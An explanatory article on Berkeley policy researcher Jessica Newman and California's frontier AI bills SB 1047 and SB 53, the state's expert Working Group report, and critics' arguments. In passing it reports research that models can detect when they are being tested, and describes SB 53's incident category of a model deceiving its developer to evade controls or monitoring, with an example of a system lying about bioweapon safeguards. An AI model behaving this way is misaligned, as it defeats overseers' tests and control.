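# Jessica Newman and California's frontier AI legislation

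## Who is Jessica Newman, and where did she and other Berkeley academics stand on SB 1047?

Jessica Newman is an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. She directs the AI Security Initiative, a research programme on AI and global security at the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. According to the undated profile *Jessica Newman* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, she works on the governance, policy and politics of AI. She compares national AI strategies and studies how to evaluate organisations that build or deploy AI and hold them to account. She trained in public policy at Harvard and in anthropology at Berkeley.

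Newman also co-directs the AI Policy Hub, which trains Berkeley researchers to work on AI governance. Her programme and the CITRIS Policy Lab, part of a University of California technology institute, jointly house the Hub, and she is an affiliated scholar of the Lab. Mengyu Han, a Hub fellow in 2024–25, looked at how to source AI incidents as evidence for policy, according to CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance* (2025). The California legislature has invited Newman to consult on AI, though her profile doesn't give a date or name a bill. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, calls her "Professor Newman", but her profile lists no professorship.

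Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's main bills on frontier models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify such models by the computing power that went into training them, which serves as a rough stand-in for what they can do. Many of the leading developers work in California, and the state has tried to regulate them since 2024:

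- February to August 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047, and both houses of the Legislature pass it.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes the bill; that month he also convenes an expert Working Group.
- June 17, 2025: The Working Group publishes the final California Report, three months after a draft.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, with praise from the Working Group's leaders in the announcement by the Office of the Governor of California (2025).
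- 2026: SB 53 takes effect on January 1. In September, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, he and lawmakers from New York and Illinois ask AI companies to agree on a framework for pacing development, a request without legal force.

### What SB 1047 required

As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost over $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) became responsible for the result once the extra training reached 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar figures could change only with inflation or a new law. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June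 draft, put the main threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time.

The bill's duties concerned "critical harm", for which it set a high threshold. Such harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The same thresholds applied when a model acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

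Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, how those tests accounted for later changes to the model, and when the developer would order a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The public would get a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could ask for the full one. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess it and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

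Starting January 1, 2026, an independent auditor would have checked developers' compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General, and the bill would have protected employees from retaliation for taking safety concerns to the state. The Attorney General could have sued for damages and court orders. The largest fines would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. They would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been about $10 million.

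### Russell's case for the bill

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI and co-wrote the field's standard textbook, was the bill's most prominent supporter at the university. On August 7, 2024, he and three other professors wrote to Newsom and the Legislature's leaders, calling SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They supported this mostly by listing what the bill left out. It created no licences, and companies needed no agency's permission to train or deploy a model. Companies also assessed their own risks and would not be strictly liable (liable regardless of fault) for a catastrophe.

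The four professors admitted that nobody knew the exact nature or timing of the dangers. In their letter, they argued that the risks were nonetheless probable and large enough to justify safety testing, and that some might arrive within years. Large developers had already voluntarily committed to much of what the bill would require. The professors took this as evidence that compliance was feasible, but they considered voluntary commitments a poor substitute for law because companies had "massive incentives" to cut corners.

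Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed the bill in a statement, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported in September. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that the big technology companies had said almost nothing about the bill's protection for whistleblowers, even in long letters of opposition.

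Russell and his co-signers rejected the claim that the bill would drive startups out of California. They argued that hardly any startup could spend $100 million on training, and that the bill covered every developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. The first point was sound at the time. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would fall under the bill.

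### The Berkeley opponents and open-source AI

Three of Russell's fellow Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, wanted Newsom to veto SB 1047, and are the first of 228 signatories to a letter to him. In *Open Letter*, Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) wrote that they favoured AI regulation if it was based on evidence and made AI concretely safer, but that SB 1047 failed this test and would stifle open-source development. Gonzalez added his own message, in which he wrote that the bill "will kill open-source development of models" and that AI researchers, including those who study safety, depend on this development.

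In this debate, an open-source model is one that anyone can download and modify. University researchers rarely have the money to train a frontier model, so they study the ones that companies give away. The $100 million threshold would have exempted university labs as developers, but it does not resolve Gonzalez's objection, because the labs worried that a company such as Meta might stop releasing its largest models.

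One argument that the bill would have had that effect concerned its shutdown requirement. Fei-Fei Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else could switch off. Li is a Stanford computer scientist whom Newsom later chose to help lead the Working Group, and her commentary was summarised by CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce and an opponent of the bill. This objection fails against the final text, which required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies under its own control, so a copy on a student's computer in Berkeley would have kept running.

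The other version is stronger. A developer also had to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model would not cause critical harm, and the bill counted removing safeguards as a modification. Someone who publishes a model for download cannot supervise what strangers do to it. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, recognised this problem in June. Under the draft it reviewed, the original developer was responsible for any fine-tuned version until the fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing as the bill's main threshold. Yet OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 training examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The committee estimated this at about 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text on which a model trains), compared with a reported 13 trillion in GPT-4's original training. It doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range.

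The Legislature then softened the duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" but kept the computing threshold for fine-tuning. A cautious company could still have decided that openly releasing a very large model was not worth the legal risk, so the incentive Gonzalez feared was real. But his "will kill" goes further than the text supports, because a duty of reasonable care does not require a guarantee of safety and the bill applied only to the largest models.

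Other Berkeley academics, whom CalChamber does not name, joined a separate statement against the bill by researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. They too feared the bill would harm open models. They also called AI risk forecasting and the assessment of models' capabilities "unscientific". If nobody can measure dangerous capabilities reliably, a duty to test for them may produce paperwork but little safety. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a similar point in a letter published by the committee's Democrats. She wrote that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill did not address.

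Russell and the bill's academic critics largely agreed about the state of the evidence, which both considered incomplete. Russell's side saw the uncertainty as a reason to make companies test, partly because testing would produce evidence. The critics wanted better evidence before the state created legal duties.

Outside the university, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who also signed the veto letter, argued that a standard of reasonable care would freeze safety work at its current level, since the safest legal course is to do what everyone else does. His objection applies to any law built on existing company practice. It had some basis in the bill, which would have required courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of its peers. But a developer that did better than its rivals would have gained by the comparison, and under the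 bill this factor was relevant "but not conclusive".

Some complaints applied less to the bill that passed. CalChamber warned on August 9 of criminal penalties and a new "Frontier Model Division". The June draft did require executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The final version required a signed statement from them, provided for civil suits, and set up a nine-member board.

### Newsom's veto

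In his veto message, Newsom agreed with the critics about the evidence, writing that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Andrew Ng (2024) quoted this line with approval in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. Ng, a computer scientist who had campaigned against the bill, thought the state should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. Newsom also objected to singling out models by size and cost, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This second objection, contrary to the first, supports a law with wider reach.

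Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, in a press release from its sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". But he welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California had a role in addressing them, and promised to work with the new expert group.

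In the article, Ng also recommends a research roadmap in which the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song and her collaborators called for more study of AI risks and more transparency about models. The roadmap is compatible with either supporting or opposing SB 1047, so Ng's praise for it does not show that Song opposed the bill.

### Newman's record on the bill

Newman did not sign the veto letter, and Russell's letter was signed only by its four authors. The Assembly committee's June 2024 list of organisations with registered positions includes neither UC Berkeley nor the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The sponsors counted over 70 academic researchers among the bill's supporters, but their release names only the four who wrote the August letter, so whether Newman was among the rest is unclear. No statement by her for or against SB 1047 has been found, so her position is unknown.

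Her endorsement of SB 53 a year later doesn't show where she stood on SB 1047 either. SB 53 imposes no new liability for harm caused by AI, and a person could easily support it while opposing SB 1047, or support both.

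## What did Newman and Berkeley contribute to the California Report?

Newman reviewed the draft of the California Report but is not one of its authors, and her comments are not public. Berkeley played a larger part, supplying one of the Working Group's three leaders and ten of the 24 people who reviewed the draft.

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Jennifer Tour Chayes, Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead the work on the California Report. Chayes is dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society; Li co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; and Cuéllar is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They were to assess what frontier models could do and how they might develop, so that the state could set practical rules. They planned a first draft for early 2025 and a final version by summer, according to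 the working group's *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024).

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists 23 contributors, of whom 14 were from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. Besides Chayes, the Berkeley contributors were Dawn Song and Joseph Gonzalez, who were senior advisers, and Meredith Lee and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who were in the writing and editing group. Gonzalez had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047.

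The Working Group published its draft on March 18, 2025, and took comments through an online form until April 8. It received more than 60 submissions, and academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. It published the final report on June 17. Governor Newsom presented the report as a guide for policymakers in California and elsewhere, while President Trump was backing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Office of Governor Newsom, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, 2025).

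### Newman's part in the review

The reviewers read the body of the draft before its public release. Bommasani and colleagues list Newman as a reviewer affiliated with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. A Berkeley notice, CITRIS's *Policy Lab affiliates review state's AI working report*, also names her, along with Brandie Nonnecke, the Lab's director, and David Evan Harris, another affiliate. The other Berkeley reviewers were Susan Graham, Deirdre Mulligan, Janet Napolitano, DJ Patil, Andrew Reddie, Pamela Samuelson and Ion Stoica.

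Newman's place on this list does not show that she agreed with the draft. Bommasani and colleagues thank the reviewers for early feedback but do not say that the reviewers endorsed the text. The reviewers had also disagreed with one another about regulation. Stoica had opposed SB 1047, while Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig had signed Russell's letter in support of it. Harris publicly criticised the final report six days after it came out. The list also covers only the March draft, and the Working Group added a good deal to the report after that.

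The contributors worked independently of their institutions, and the report lists their affiliations only to identify them. Newman therefore did not speak for Berkeley in this role either. Neither did Chayes, even though she is a dean, and the report does not represent a position of the university.

No published comments by Newman on the draft have been found. The Working Group promised not to publish or attribute the responses to its form, and its summary of them includes no names. Some respondents released their own comments, so outsiders can compare their requests with the final text. Without published comments from Newman, they cannot trace any change in the report to her.

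The California Report's references include one work that Newman co-wrote, the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by 96 experts led by Bengio. The Working Group relied on it for its account of what AI models can do and what risks they pose, so she contributed indirectly to the California Report's scientific basis. But Song, Raji and Russell also co-wrote the assessment, and the reference list doesn't show who wrote what. The list includes nothing from Newman's own centre.

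### "Trust but verify"

The Working Group argued that developers know more about their models than anyone else but have commercial reasons to withhold bad news. It concluded that the state should draw on what companies know and let outsiders check it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

The report's main cautionary examples were tobacco and oil companies, whose own research pointed to serious harm while they told the public that the science was uncertain. The Working Group added that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Some commenters still disliked the comparison because AI companies already publish safety reports and arrange outside tests, though they do so voluntarily. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, welcomed the draft and pointed out that frontier companies were not required to have a safety policy or publish their tests, and that not all of them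 did.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to disclose more about where they get training data, how they manage risks, how they protect their models from theft and how they test them before release. They also wanted better information about how people use the models. They cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public, as evidence that voluntary disclosure had fallen short. Developers averaged 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for effects after release. Two of the report's contributors, Bommasani and Percy Liang, also co-wrote the index.

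Disclosure can reveal only what a company has found, so the Working Group also recommended assessment by third parties with no commercial tie to the developer. One obstacle was that companies' terms of service often forbade safety research, and researchers who found flaws risked losing access or being sued. The proposed remedy was a "safe harbor", a legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest. Security researchers who look for software flaws already have similar protections.

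Whistleblower protection would bring out information that a company had decided to withhold. Existing laws mostly protect employees who report lawbreaking, but a company could release a dangerous model against its own safety policy without breaking any law. The Working Group suggested that legislators consider covering good-faith reports of risk. It left open whether contractors should have the same protection as employees.

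The Working Group proposed incident reporting, which it called "adverse event reporting", for harm that appears after release. Developers would have to report certain events to the government, and users could do so voluntarily. The list of reportable events would be short at first, because too many minor reports can hide the serious ones, and officials would revise it as they learned more. The government would pass reports to agencies with relevant expertise. The proposal built on a 2023 recommendation from a federal advisory committee, which some of the Working Group's writers had helped draft. The Working Group acknowledged that such systems need staff to investigate reports, and that companies in other fields often fail to report even when the law requires it.

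Finally, the Working Group considered how a law should determine which companies and models it covers. It compared four kinds of threshold:

| What the threshold measures | Example | The Working Group's view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Generally undesirable: a small company can build a risky model |
| The cost of development | Computing power used in training | Not to be used alone |
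| The model | Results on tests of dangerous capabilities | Promising, but few tests are trustworthy enough |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

Computing power is practical to use as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training begins and there are accepted ways to measure it. But it is a poor guide to risk, because it does not reflect how widely people use a model, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Developers were also starting to get better results by using more computing when a model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that training compute works best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They also wanted officials to be able to replace the measure, not just change the threshold.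 This partly addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost.

The Working Group did not argue for or against any bill, which probably helped its draft win support from people who had disagreed about SB 1047. Dean Ball, a researcher who had criticised that bill, called the draft a "promising step", according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed the bill, told the news site CalMatters that the draft "seems like progress", though he wanted more specific proposals. Wiener told CalMatters that his office was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53.

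### Evidence of severe risk in the draft and the final text

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, so the Working Group's view of the evidence mattered politically. The group followed the *International AI Safety Report* in dividing risks into two categories. There was already clear evidence of harm from scams, biased outputs and privacy violations, while the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of human control over AI was growing but still unclear.

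SiliconANGLE reported that the draft called the evidence on this second group "inconclusive". The final text still uses that word, but Bommasani and colleagues added that evidence had grown since March that models could help novices obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of AI.

Some of the new evidence was substantial. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The report also cites research suggesting that models can often detect when they are being tested, in which case safety tests may understate the danger. Other items give weaker support to the claim of growth since March. The passage cites warnings that OpenAI and Anthropic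 published in late February, before the draft came out. It also notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a question-and-answer test, but that test measures knowledge, not whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

Much of this came from companies' voluntary reports. That fits the Working Group's case for transparency, because the state was learning about the most serious risks only from companies that chose to disclose them.

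A change of wording also made the final text more respectful towards people concerned about extreme risks. The draft referred to "those who speculate about the most extreme risks", and the final version to "those whose analysis points to" them. In both versions, the Working Group was unsure whether these people were right, but wrote that if they were, inaction would have extremely serious consequences.

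### What the critics asked for and what they got

The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) objected to the draft's presumption that advanced neural networks are dangerous and need "guardrails". The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions, wanted the Working Group to explain why new rules were necessary when existing laws could often apply (*Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*). The Working Group instead added the evidence of danger described above, but its position on existing law was closer to the Alliance's. The final text states that agencies may be able to deal with many AI harms under powers they already have, and that a review of those powers would show where new ones are needed.

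The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, liked the draft's focus on transparency but warned that a law forcing companies to publish information could violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. CDT (2025) asked the Working Group to address this, and the final version explains that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive. It also cites the CDT guide recommended in those comments, which suggests that the comments had an effect.

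CDT also asked for incentives to let qualified outsiders test models before release, with less success. The final text calls for companies to disclose how much access outside testers had before release and whether the company paid them. But its proposals for third-party assessment still mainly concern researchers who study models already available.

The draft's section on whistleblowers gave the example of conduct that poses a risk and violates company policy but breaks no law. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Bullock and Arnold, two lawyers at the think tank Institute for Law & AI, worried that legislators would treat the breach of policy as a condition for protection. A company could then reduce its exposure by adopting a weak safety policy, or none. Bullock and Arnold proposed protecting anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting a specific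 and substantial danger to the public. They also noted that the draft had overlooked California's existing whistleblower law, which covers private employees who report lawbreaking.

The Working Group kept the disputed wording and still did not mention the California law. The report's next sentence suggests protecting a "broader range of activities", so the narrow reading is not the most natural one. But the lawyers' wording would have removed the doubt, and it is hard to justify leaving the state's own law out of advice to its Legislature.

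The most far-reaching criticism concerned liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm. The draft suggested that insurance could encourage companies to take public safety into account. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, replied that a company has little reason to insure itself against harm it will never have to pay for. They argued that liability suits an uncertain technology because the cost to a company rises with the harm, and lawmakers don't need to know in advance which precautions will work. They also feared that legislators might offer AI companies immunity from lawsuits in return for transparency. The Working Group left its sentence on insurance unchanged but added a note that the report's "safe harbor" was for outside researchers, not developers.

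Harris had reviewed the draft alongside Newman. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025), Stein and Harris complained that the final report did not substantively address liability. They feared that legislators would expect Newsom to veto any new liability bill, and that the report had come too late in the year for one to pass in 2025. Their complaint is largely fair, because the report discusses lawsuits mostly as an expense that companies can avoid by being open about risks. Stein and Harris still supported SB 53 and thought the report could be read as implicitly endorsing bills like it.

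## Why did Newman support SB 53?

Newman's one public reason for supporting SB 53 was that she expected it to make AI companies publish information that would help reveal dangers in time. She gave it in a press release of praise for the bill, which Senator Scott Wiener's office issued while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. The release is undated, but Wiener's staff wrote that the bill had passed the week before. The Senate took its final vote, 29 to 8, on September 13, 2025, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Her statement therefore dates from the following week, one to two weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

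In the statement, Newman first described her research, which concerns how AI companies can manage risks, especially risks to society. She then said that by building on companies' voluntary commitments, SB 53 would produce "public information that helps surface signs of threats in a timely manner". Wiener's office added that she was speaking in her personal capacity and not for UC Berkeley. (Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who also appears in the release, is a different person.)

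The University of California did support the bill as an institution. It is listed as a registered supporter in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 11 hearing. The university had its own interest in the bill, which included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably within the university. Newman's statement doesn't mention CalCompute.

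In her sentence, Newman claimed that SB 53 builds on voluntary commitments, that it will produce public information, and that this information will help people notice threats in time. She didn't say how likely a catastrophe was, or that the bill would make any model safe.

In the same release, Stuart Russell urged Newsom to sign the bill, saying that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future and that the law demanded less of AI companies than of sandwich shops. His argument would support a stricter law at least as well, since a sandwich shop has to meet hygiene standards and let inspectors in, and SB 53 requires nothing comparable of an AI company. Newman's argument fits the bill more closely because it depends on what companies would have to disclose.

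### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any further training by the developer counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 1047 had combined the same computing threshold with the cost of training.

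The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
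- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and follow it. The framework describes how the company uses national and international standards, and its thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It also covers the safeguards the company applies in response, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

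Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to provide only basic information, including the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

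Companies use some models internally for months before releasing them, and never release others. Large developers must therefore send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

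- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

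Members of the public can report incidents too, but Cal OES has to review only the developers' reports. It can pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary that leaves out names and combines the cases.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI had recommended similar wording to the Working Group, though for a wider range of people and dangers. Large developers must also run an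 anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. The Attorney General will summarise the whistleblower reports each year from 2027.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the transparency rules, and only against large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue. A developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

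| Channel | Who sees the information | Which of Newman's claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The public, with redactions | Builds on voluntary commitments; public information |
| Transparency report | The public, with redactions, by the time of release | Public information; timely warning if the company found the danger before release |
| Assessments of internal use | Cal OES, in confidence | Timely warning, but only to the state |
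| Incident reports | Cal OES, and other officials if it passes them on; combined yearly summary from 2027 | Timely warning, but only to the state |
| Whistleblower reports | The Attorney General, a federal authority or the company; combined yearly summary from 2027 | Possible early warning, but not to the public |

The public may have to request the yearly summaries. The Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that Cal OES would "publish" them, but the statute only requires Cal OES to send them to the Legislature and the governor. The original incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, but the exemption does not mention the summaries, so the public could probably obtain them.

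### How well the law fits her statement

The claim about voluntary commitments is the easiest to confirm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish how they measure and manage the risks of their frontier models, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), which Newman co-wrote, describes these promises. SB 53 requires much the same by law. The Legislature wrote in the bill that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

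Her second claim is also sound, because the frameworks and transparency reports are public. The third is harder to support, because the public cannot see the fastest reports under SB 53. Suppose a company finds that an unreleased model is evading the company's monitoring. Cal OES might hear about it within 15 days or in the next quarterly summary, but the public might learn nothing until the model is released.

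The list of incidents also limits how many early signs the state will receive. Three of the four kinds require that harm has already occurred, so SB 53 does not require a company to report the theft of its model weights if nobody is hurt. The fourth, deception by a model, can count before anyone is harmed. Wiener's office gave the example of a system that lies to its developer about how well the controls against bioweapons are working.

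Newman said only that public information "helps" and didn't explain how. The law best supports reading her statement to mean that the information helps indirectly, because employees and the Attorney General can more easily notice when a company breaks its promises if those promises are published.

The bill's text from a few weeks earlier would have supported Newman's statement better. Before the final vote, legislators narrowed the incident list to events that mostly involve actual harm and made the assessments of internal use confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters. Wiener's office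 released Newman's statement after these changes, while the weaker bill awaited Newsom's signature.

### Her earlier work on standards and thresholds

Newman had argued almost two years earlier that voluntary commitments needed legal force. In December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, she and five co-authors wrote in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) that the upheaval showed the "fragility" of commitments that depend on executives' support. They called for safety standards, a legal duty to follow them, and regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. They were writing mainly about federal policy, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so the article doesn't show what she thought of that bill.

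The article also describes a problem that disclosure could ease. The team had drawn up risk-management practices and checked how far the developers of GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 had followed them. As outsiders, they could use only published information, and had to enter "Unclear" where there was too little of it. SB 53's reports would give researchers more information, at least about large developers.

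Newman's centre has since updated those practices. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) published version 1.1 of *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* in January, with Newman as the second of eight authors. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls it the first annual update. The trade publication PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the centre released a separate profile for AI agents in February 2026, also with Newman as second author.

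The general-purpose profile explains how developers can apply existing standards to their models, mainly the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, so a company could use the profile to meet that duty. But the law requires only a description, not the minimum practices that the profile sets out, and it doesn't name a standard that companies must adopt.

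The same difference appears with thresholds. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to set limits that prevent unacceptable risks. They quote NIST's advice to stop development and deployment safely when catastrophic risks are present, until the developer can manage them. Under SB 53, a company must describe its thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them, but the law doesn't require it to stop. SB 1047 would have blocked some releases.

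Raman and colleagues, with Newman as the last of five authors, also argued that the choice of limits "cannot be left to industry actors alone", because companies, countries and the public differ in how much risk they will accept. SB 53 leaves that choice to each company, whereas Raman and colleagues wanted regulators to establish how much harm is intolerable and developers to show that their models stay below that level. They also cited a survey in which between 51 and 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

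They also recommended a margin of safety. For weapons of mass destruction, they would set the threshold at the point where a model becomes substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. For models anyone can download, they suggested a threshold well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "expert-level assistance". A company can set its own warning thresholds lower, but the law doesn't require it to.

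SB 53 therefore enacts only part of what Newman and her co-authors had proposed. Her support is still consistent with those proposals, since people often back a bill that does only part of what they want. She didn't say in her statement whether she wanted California to go further.

### Disclosure without a safety standard

CalChamber and two technology associations objected in a joint letter that the law was aimed at the wrong companies. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The California Report had made the same point. The objection also counts against Newman's second claim, because a smaller developer doesn't have to publish any risk assessment, however capable its model. The Legislature partly conceded the point by writing in the bill that smaller companies' models might need further legislation and telling the Department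 of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year.

A more serious problem is that the law requires companies to disclose their safety practices but sets no minimum for them. Before the final vote, the Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company could set its thresholds very high, promise little and still comply. Because companies can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, they also have a reason to promise less. *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, called the bill SB 1047's "weaker sequel".

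Legislators had also removed the main check on whether companies keep their promises, which was a yearly outside audit of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocols. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill still required these audits in July, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. When Newsom signed the final version, the Working Group's leaders said it "moves us towards" their principle of "trust but verify" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Without audits, verification depends mostly on employees who speak up and on the Attorney General.

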